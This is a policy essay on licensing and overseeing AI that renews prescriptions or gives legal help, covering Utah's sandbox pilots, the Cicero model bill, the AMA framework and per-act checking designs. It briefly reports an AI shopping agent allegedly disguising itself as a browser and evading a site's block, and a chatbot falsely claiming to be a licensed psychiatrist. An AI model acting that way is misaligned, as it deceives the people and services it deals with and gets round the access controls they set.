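Surescripts can show which drugs a patient has received, but not a kidney test result showing that one of them is unsafe for that patient. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's health record from an ordinary clinic, comparing a strict requirement, no requirement and a compromise.

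Under the strict option, Doctronic could renew a drug only if it retrieved the record or the patient had a free video appointment. The office worried that this would exclude the people who most needed the service, because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended the compromise, in which Doctronic encourages patients to share their record or book the appointment, but can still renew if they decline both. Doctronic must then document why they declined.

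The office pointed out that human prescribers often work with incomplete records too. A covering doctor may approve a queue of renewals without reviewing each one closely, and Utah pharmacists can already give some patients an emergency 30-day supply without contacting the prescriber. But the office conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that records matter most for long-term illness, which the pilot is mainly used for.

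The memo's case for the compromise rests partly on the claim that the permitted list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to accept because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memo itself describes kidney tests as relevant. The memo also proposes that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, have a recent blood test on file. For drugs like these, requiring the test result would be safer than encouraging patients to share it, and would not exclude people renewing an allergy spray.

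The memo also dealt with who pays when a renewal causes harm. Doctronic's terms stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice waiver deleted and the cap lifted for renewals in the pilot. Companies in the sandbox must now carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or show that they can pay claims themselves.

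### First prescriptions for acne

Utah has since extended the sandbox from prescription renewals to initial prescriptions. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that its app could issue first prescriptions for acne creams to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of oversight. Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews the results daily. After that, doctors check a sample each week.

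The state requires two independent doctors to approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance to the next stage, a company must show at least 95% agreement with doctors and no case in which the system continued past a mandatory stop. Nolla's app must turn away or refer minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. It can choose only from approved treatments and cannot prescribe pills.

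A system that made no errors with 100 patients could still have an error rate of 3%. That would be far too high for a blood thinner, but it may be acceptable for a cream that a patient can stop using. In the net-value test, a small L lowers the value of a doctor's approval.

The sandbox has other prescription pilots. *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*, from the Utah Department of Commerce, describes Legion Health's pilot, which covers renewals of psychiatric drugs other than antipsychotics. Legion's system must hand the patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts or signs of mania. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that in October Utah also added August AI, which will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will design pelvic floor exercises. Neither had started by 8 October. Stevens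 also reports that state-approved evaluators will now vet new proposals. The state had about 40 proposals waiting when it prepared its slides for the medical board.

Federal law could still restrict these systems. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled no plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot. A later administration could decide differently. Utah officials are also reconsidering, since a November draft bill would not count sampling or after-the-fact checks as meaningful review.

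### Supervised alternatives to a law firm

Utah began a similar experiment with legal services in August 2020. The state's Supreme Court let approved companies have non-lawyer owners, or give legal help through trained non-lawyers and software. Companies had to report data on their services, and officials checked whether customers had got a wrong legal result, lost a right through ignorance or bad advice, or bought a service they did not need.

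In its early years, the programme recorded roughly one complaint of harm for every few thousand services. That rate is encouraging, but it may miss some harm, because a tenant who drops a good claim on bad advice may never discover the mistake. The companies also handled different work from ordinary lawyers, so the two groups' complaint rates would be hard to compare.

The court later narrowed the programme. It moved the programme's office to the Utah State Bar, the lawyers' own organisation, and expected companies to show that they would reach people existing services did not. Researchers at Stanford Law School counted 39 approved companies in 2022 and 11 in 2025. The complaint rate does not explain this decline, but some companies may have preferred Arizona.

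Arizona has issued lasting licences to firms with non-lawyer owners since 2021, and had approved 136 firms by April 2025. Each firm must have a lawyer responsible for compliance, and the people who give legal advice still need a licence. An AI company can therefore own the firm that checks its agent's work, but licensed people must still do the checking. Eudia, which sells AI tools to companies' legal departments, opened a law firm in Arizona in 2025.

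In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses most English law firms, approved Garfield AI, a firm built around AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. It drafts reminders, formal demands and court documents, with prices that started at £2 for a polite letter. The regulator asked how the company would check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not propose case law, so there is little risk of invented cases. The client must approve each step, and named solicitors are responsible for the output. Philip Young, a litigator and co-founder, planned to check every document at first and later only a sample, much as in Utah.

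English law made Garfield's approval easier. Anyone in England may give ordinary legal advice, and the law reserves only certain acts, such as conducting a lawsuit, to authorised people. The regulator could therefore concentrate on one firm and one kind of claim without deciding whether every chatbot practises law. If Garfield makes a mistake, the client has an insured firm to hold responsible, but approval does not show that Garfield wins more debt claims or makes fewer mistakes than a solicitor.

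### Medical questions at home

Doctronic also runs a free chat service that the Utah agreement does not cover. That service had handled more than 14 million chats by the time Doctronic applied for the pilot. The supervised renewal service received 2,317 requests in the first nine months of 2026.

General chatbots are used even more widely. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. The count includes questions about insurance bills as well as symptoms, and it does not measure how many people acted on the answers. Some users had no practical alternative, and others were preparing for a doctor's appointment.

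An experiment by University of Oxford researchers suggests that a chatbot's medical knowledge is a poor predictor of how well people do when they use it. The researchers gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. The AI models on their own named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than a control group that used its normal sources. Some people left out important details, and others overlooked a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, so newer ones may be better at getting patients to supply missing details.

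Evidence of harm to real users mostly comes from individual cases. In 2025 American doctors described a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never obtained his conversation, so they could not establish what the chatbot had told him. Nobody can calculate an error rate from one published case, and medical journals rarely describe users whom a chatbot has helped.

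### Court filings without lawyers

People who use chatbots for legal help are easier to study if they go to court, because their filings are public. Anand Shah and Joshua Levy found that people other than prisoners represented themselves in about 11% of US federal civil cases for many years, and in almost 17% in 2025. These litigants' filings also show signs of AI writing, which together with the increase suggests that AI is bringing more people to court without lawyers. Other changes, such as in the kinds of cases people bring, could also have contributed.

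More filings could mean that tenants and workers are finally pursuing good claims, or that courts and defendants are spending more time on bad ones, as the insurer alleges in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*. The totals don't show which is happening. It would help to know how often judges dismiss such cases early, compared with similar cases before chatbots.

Invented citations are one clear sign of failure, and they appear in filings by both lawyers and people without lawyers. The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a worldwide database of court decisions on AI-invented material, and by early 2026 more than half of those decisions involved people without lawyers. Nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI, so this does not show that lawyers are more careful.

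Courts can see far more unlicensed use of AI than a medical board can, because a litigant has to hand documents to a judge, the opposing side has a reason to check them, and the clerk keeps copies. But if a tenant asks a chatbot whether to accept $400 of his deposit and let the landlord keep the rest, no court will see the answer.

### Agents that borrow a customer's login

An AI agent can also get around an access restriction by using its customer's account. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over this practice in federal court in California in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can sign in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and buy one. Amazon alleged that the agent had presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity had evaded a technical block within a day.

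Perplexity replied that the customer had given permission, and that an agent should have the same access as the person it works for. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ruled that Amazon was likely to win under federal and state computer-access laws. In her view, the customer's permission did not replace the need for Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' password-protected accounts, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold later that month while Perplexity appealed.

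The same appeals court had decided a similar case in 2016. Power Ventures let people manage several social networks through one website, and used their Facebook logins with their consent. The court held that Power broke federal law when it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. If that reasoning applies to AI agents, a bank or a multiple listing service could exclude a customer's agent by sending the agent's maker a letter, without a licensing statute or proof that the agent is unsafe.

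Amazon has a legitimate security reason to restrict outside agents, since an agent with access to an account could order the wrong goods or fall for a fraudulent page. It also has a commercial motive, because it earns money from advertisements that an agent may ignore and has its own AI shopping assistant. The access laws do not require a judge to decide which motive is stronger.

An AI agent has little incentive to identify itself to a shop or bank, because doing so makes it easy to block, while an agent that imitates a browser may get through. The disguised agent's purchases look like the customer's own, so neither the shop nor an investigator can easily count its mistakes. A shop or bank that wants to know which agents are using its customers' accounts would have to let some of them in.

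### What a regulator can see

A regulator in Utah can learn much more about Doctronic's renewals than about the same company's free chats.

| Question | Supervised renewals in Utah | Advice from a chatbot at home |
|---|---|---|
| How many people use it? | Doctronic reports accepted and denied requests every month | The company can choose what to publish |
| What did the AI decide? | Doctronic must log each decision for review | The user and the company may hold a record |
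| How often is it wrong? | Doctors' disagreements give a rough guide, and outsiders are checking the data | Experiments and individual cases give clues |
| Who was harmed? | Doctronic reports complaints and bad outcomes that it learns of | Doctors, courts or reporters may discover a case |
| How can the state stop it? | It can end the agreement for any reason | It usually has to prove a breach of the law |

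The state's supervision of Doctronic has gaps. According to State of Utah slides for its medical AI working group, there is no standard way to report near misses, bias or harm from AI. The reports also don't compare Doctronic's patients with similar patients who renewed prescriptions through an ordinary clinic. Clinics don't have to report how often their doctors approve renewals they should have refused, so the state has no baseline for judging Doctronic.

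The detailed duties in these pilots bind only deployers who seek permission, but states can still prosecute others. According to Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*, Pennsylvania has accused Character.AI, a chatbot company, of practising medicine without a licence after a chatbot claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. That claim was easy to prove false. A prosecutor would have a weaker case against a company whose chatbot gave bad advice but admitted it was software.

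Utah could demand monthly reports because Doctronic needed the state's cooperation to issue prescriptions that pharmacists would fill. A company that only gives advice needs nothing from a pharmacist or a licensing board, so a state has little to offer it in return for the same information.

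## Proposals to license AI systems or check their acts

Utah's prescription pilots depend on agreements that run for a year at a time and that the state can cancel at will. A company that wants to renew prescriptions across the country needs a more permanent arrangement. Policy groups, doctors and academics have proposed several, which differ mainly in what needs approval.

| Design | Evidence required | Who can withdraw approval | Who pays for harm |
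|---|---|---|---|
| License the company | Results at least as good as a competent clinician's | A state licensing official | The company and its insurer, with a cap on some damages at first |
| Authorise one clinical function | Evidence before use, then continued good performance | Whoever gave the authorisation | The developer, the health system or the physician, depending on what each controlled |
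| Approve the model as a prescriber | A federal device review, plus a state law | Federal regulators or the state | Whoever is liable under existing state law |
| Check each act | Signed records showing that the act meets set rules | Whoever sets the rules | Depends on whether the agent, a record or a rule was wrong |

### Licensing the company

The most detailed proposal is a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group co-founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the technology company Palantir. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The details below are from version 2.0, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), published in August. According to Nonalgorithmic, version 2.1 followed on 25 September with the same timetable,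 voting rule and liability limits.

The bill would let a state license a company as a health care provider. Software that only suggests options to a doctor would usually need no licence, while software that diagnoses or prescribes without a human reviewing each case would always need one. A licensed company could prescribe non-controlled drugs within its approved scope, and a pharmacist would still dispense them.

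The first licence is provisional and normally lasts two years, during which the head of the state's licensing division can limit the number of patients or require a doctor to review the first cases. The company gets a full licence if it performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". States do not ask most clinics to prove their results in this way. The company must also carry malpractice insurance, report serious incidents and show no advertising during consultations.

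Other provisions are much weaker. The official has 30 days to check that an application is complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the company's research needs an ethics review. If the official misses the deadline, the company gets a provisional licence as soon as one of its officers swears that it meets the minimum requirements. That licence lasts for 90 days or until the official decides. A service handling 10,000 renewals a day could complete 900,000 in 90 days, even if nobody in government had read its evidence. A hostile regulator could otherwise block a service by never answering, but a right to go to court for a decision would also discourage delay, without exposing patients to an unexamined system.

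The bill also makes it hard to add safety rules later. Any general rule that materially restricts AI providers needs six votes on a nine-member advisory board, whose members the governor appoints and can dismiss at any time. Four are clinicians, one represents the public, and four are experts in fields such as health technology, AI or patient safety. Those four experts could together block a rule that the other five members supported. Four similar experts could also have blocked a rule under Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026), which required eight votes out of 11. Cicero's bill does not bar people who work for AI companies from the expert seats, though some of the experts might have no stake in AI.

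The Cicero Institute presents the two-thirds vote as a defence against professional turf wars. North Carolina's dental board is a good example of the problem. But the vote replaces one possible form of capture with another, because a minority friendly to AI companies could block safety rules. If a company's product is faulty, the official can still suspend or revoke its licence without the board's approval.

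*The AI Clinical Services Act*, a Cicero Institute summary for legislators, says the medical board would verify safety data before a company gets full access. In version 2.0, the licensing official verifies the data instead, and the medical board may not restrict doctors' use of a licensed AI service.

Three further provisions could let mistakes spread or go unexplained:

- Companies must keep a copy of each version of their system for two years, so that investigators can replay a decision. They need not keep parts they cannot access, such as another company's language model, which in many products will be the part that made the decision.
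- A company may exceed its limits on patient numbers or location for people with a "high need", including those with severe or multiple chronic illnesses, if a physician attests to it. These patients may have few alternatives, but they also have the most to lose from a mistake.
- A state must generally license any company that another state has fully authorised, unless that state's rules are materially weaker. Companies would therefore have a reason to apply first wherever approval was easiest.

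### Who pays under the Cicero bill

Patients could sue the licensed company for malpractice, which is a clear improvement on a free chatbot, whose maker can argue that it never agreed to treat anyone. During the provisional period, however, the bill caps damages for non-economic losses, such as pain, at an amount each state would choose. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or to economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages. The cap would most affect children and retired people, who have little or no income to lose. Many states already cap these damages for doctors.

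A larger difficulty is that the system could repeat a mistake across many patients, and the claims could exceed the company's insurance. The bill's example of adequate insurance is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. If a flaw harmed 2% of 10,000 patients and each lost $20,000, as in the inhaler example, the claims would come to $4 million. The company would also have posted a bond, but it could be as small as $50,000. The official could require more insurance from a large service, and should, because a start-up may be unable to pay the rest.

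The bill's supporters have money at stake. The Cicero Institute's earlier memo, *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), promises a route to reimbursement, "legal certainty for investors" and open markets for start-ups. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted the bill's text as a draft titled *Clinical AI Services Act*.

Azra Bihorac, the physician who writes Nonalgorithmic, objects that a medical licence binds a person whom a board can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice. Under the bill, software makes the choice, and the company's medical director is not automatically liable for it. This fairly describes what patients would lose, though boards often fail to discipline the doctors they license. Nurses have also resisted giving software clinical authority, as with AB 1979 in California.

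### Authorising a function

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main national organisation of US doctors, has moved from general opposition towards limited approval. In June 2026 its delegates voted to seek laws requiring AI tools to work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician". Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* traces the policy to Texas doctors, who oppose AI as an independent prescriber. But in the same resolution, quoted in Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), the delegates also told the AMA to study how governments might regulate and license autonomous AI.

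Some members wanted to rule out AI prescribers and independent licences for AI "providers". *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) proposed model legislation against both and named the Cicero bill as one of the reasons.

The AMA published its own framework on 13 October. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework requires evidence before an AI agent performs a clinical function and good performance afterwards. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable. A footnote that Nonalgorithmic quotes defines licensure as permission to operate "in a defined clinical capacity" and distinguishes this from a licence to practise medicine. In November, AMA policy explicitly ruled out AI as a licensed physician.

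A state could authorise an AI system to renew salbutamol for patients with stable asthma, but not to change the dose or treat a chest infection. A doctor's licence covers all of these because someone who has finished medical school can usually do the simpler tasks. That assumption is unsafe for software, which may renew an inhaler correctly thousands of times and then give bad advice about a cough. Regulators can also test a narrow function with fewer cases.

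A liability brief followed on 29 October. It divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). A developer would be responsible for a system that misread a dose, a clinic for switching the system on without connecting it to patients' allergy records, and a physician for ignoring a clear warning. This gives each party a reason to fix what it controls. But an injured patient may have to sue all three to find out which was at fault, whereas under Cicero's bill the patient at least knows which company to sue.

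The AMA has its own interests to protect. Its standing policy, which Tyroch's resolution reprints, defines a "qualified human" in medical AI as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. That excludes nurse practitioners, even though many states let them prescribe without a physician. Under the same policy, physicians should not be liable for a tool's performance if they had no reason to suspect a problem. Cicero's bill and the AMA's policy both limit the liability of the people whose business they are meant to protect.

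The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) gives physicians a central part in deciding which tasks should remain physician-led. Physicians know the work best, but they also earn money from it. At its June meeting, the AMA also strengthened its support for physician ownership of medical practices, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. These financial interests don't make the AMA's safety concerns wrong, but they are a reason to have someone else, such as an independent evaluator, decide when the evidence is good enough.

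### Approving a model for the whole country

Cicero's bill does not authorise anything that federal law expressly prohibits, so it leaves open whether software, or the company that runs it, counts as a practitioner whose prescriptions pharmacies may fill.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would let AI qualify as a practitioner and prescribe a drug if state law authorises the AI to prescribe that drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the AI as a device. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, after an earlier version had lapsed. This one will also lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

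Cicero's main licence is for services that do not rely on the FDA, and the institute promotes it as a way to avoid years of device review. A company with that licence would meet the federal bill's second condition only if it also had FDA approval. Otherwise, pharmacists would still have a reason to refuse its prescriptions.

Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues argued in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025 that regulators should assess clinical AI more as they assess clinicians, because rules written for devices suit it poorly. The table applies the comparison with clinicians to an AI system that renews prescriptions.

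| Stage | Physician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | Medical school and national exams | Tests on cases the developer has not seen |
| Supervised practice | Residency in a hospital or clinic | A pilot in which clinicians review its decisions |
| Scope | Broad, with limits set mostly by training and custom | A list of permitted drugs and patients |
| Keeping up | Continuing education | A new test after each significant change to the model |
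| Discipline | A board restricts one person | A regulator stops one version everywhere |

The comparison with physicians is weakest on continued competence, because a physician remains the same person after passing the exams, while a company may replace its model several times during a two-year trial. The first year's results would then be poor evidence about the system that patients use in the second. Cicero's bill ties a company's authority to the specifications it submitted, but does not define how large a change requires a new test.

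A single national body would have advantages for the other stages. It could test a model once instead of fifty times, and combine reports from every state. Suppose a flaw harms one patient in every 50,000. A state with 20,000 renewals a year would probably record no cases that year, while a national body covering two million would record about 40. But a national body's mistakes could affect patients in every state, and lobbyists would have a single target.

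The FDA may also need a new law to take on this role, because states regulate the practice of medicine. Federal officials are considering rules for devices that use generative AI, but some legal experts question the agency's authority over a device that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

### Checking each act

All of these designs involve approving something in advance and then trusting it to behave. Another approach is to check every act, whether a person or an AI system proposes it. The market access rule already requires this for share orders. Hadfield and Koh raise the related idea of a digital counterpart to occupational licensing, and software could verify such a licence when an agent tries to act.

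For medical or legal work, a check has to cover facts that the agent might get wrong. One solution is an attestation, a digitally signed statement from an institution about something it is in a position to know. A renewal could work like this:

1. The agent sends a request that identifies the patient, the drug, the dose and the prescription it wants to renew.
2. The clinic's record system signs a statement of the relevant facts, such as the patient's allergies and the date of the last asthma review. Nobody can alter the statement without invalidating the signature.
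3. The prescription network signs a list of the drugs the patient has recently received.
4. A checking program, run by someone other than the agent's supplier, compares the request with published rules. The rules might require the same drug and dose as before, a review within the past year, and no sign that the patient is using too many inhalers.
5. If the request passes, the program signs a permission that is valid once and expires soon. If it fails, or a statement is missing, the request goes to a clinician.
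6. The pharmacy verifies the permission before it dispenses the drug, and the program keeps a log.

A program would apply the overuse rule every time, whereas a doctor with a long queue might forget to count. It could also be very cheap. Suppose a check costs $1 and sends 5% of renewals to a doctor, at the $40 per renewal in the inhaler example. The average cost is then $3 per renewal. With the same error rate and loss, a program that caught 21% of the agent's errors would be worth about as much as a doctor who caught 30%, because the doctor's review costs much more. All these figures are invented, and nobody has measured what share of real errors such rules would catch.

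The method can detect a wrong dose, but not an illness that began yesterday and hasn't been recorded. If a clinic recorded the wrong allergy, the program would approve the wrong drug with a valid signature. The method would work for checking a citation in a legal brief, since a court database could provide proof that the case exists, but not for checking the choice of legal strategy.

It would also need legal backing, because a signed permission is not a practitioner's prescription. That backing might come from a standing order, in which a doctor authorises pharmacists in advance to supply a drug to anyone who meets set conditions. States used standing orders to make naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, available without an individual prescription.

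### The daughter's inhaler under each design

Under every design, a pharmacist would still check the prescription before handing over the inhaler. The designs differ in the earlier steps and in who can charge for them.

| Design | Who approves this renewal | Main safeguard that survives | Effect on rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| License the company | The company's AI | Insurance, incident reports and the threat to the licence | Removes doctors' control of renewals, but may protect the first licensed companies |
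| Authorise one function | The AI, at a physician's direction | A physician who can intervene | Keeps physicians' control, though each renewal may take less of their time |
| Approve the model | The approved AI | Testing before use | Removes doctors' control, but favours developers who can afford federal review |
| Check each act | The checking program, or a clinician if a rule fails | The same check on every renewal | Removes the fee for routine cases, but lets record holders charge for signatures |

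Licensing the company would probably lower prices fastest. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, compared with the $30 doctor's fee in the inhaler example. Cicero's bill would also stop insurers from refusing to cover a service solely because a licensed AI company provided it. But the cost of insurance, a medical director and a two-year trial could keep small rivals out, and the companies that entered the market first could then raise their prices.

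The AMA's approach keeps a person in charge who might notice that the daughter's condition has worsened. But if a physician can direct the AI just by signing a protocol once a year, families would pay for the physician's authorization without having the physician monitor the patient.

Approving a model nationally gives the family the same tested system in both states, which would help during the move. It protects them less against a bad record or a misunderstood answer, because the model was tested long before the parents made their request.

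Under the last design, the new gatekeepers would be the clinics and software companies that hold the records. Epic's dispute with Particle shows how they could use privacy as a reason to refuse. A state would therefore have to require them to sign accurate statements for any authorised request, at a regulated price. The parents could then use an agent they run themselves, because the pharmacy would rely on the signed permission and would not need to know which software wrote the request.
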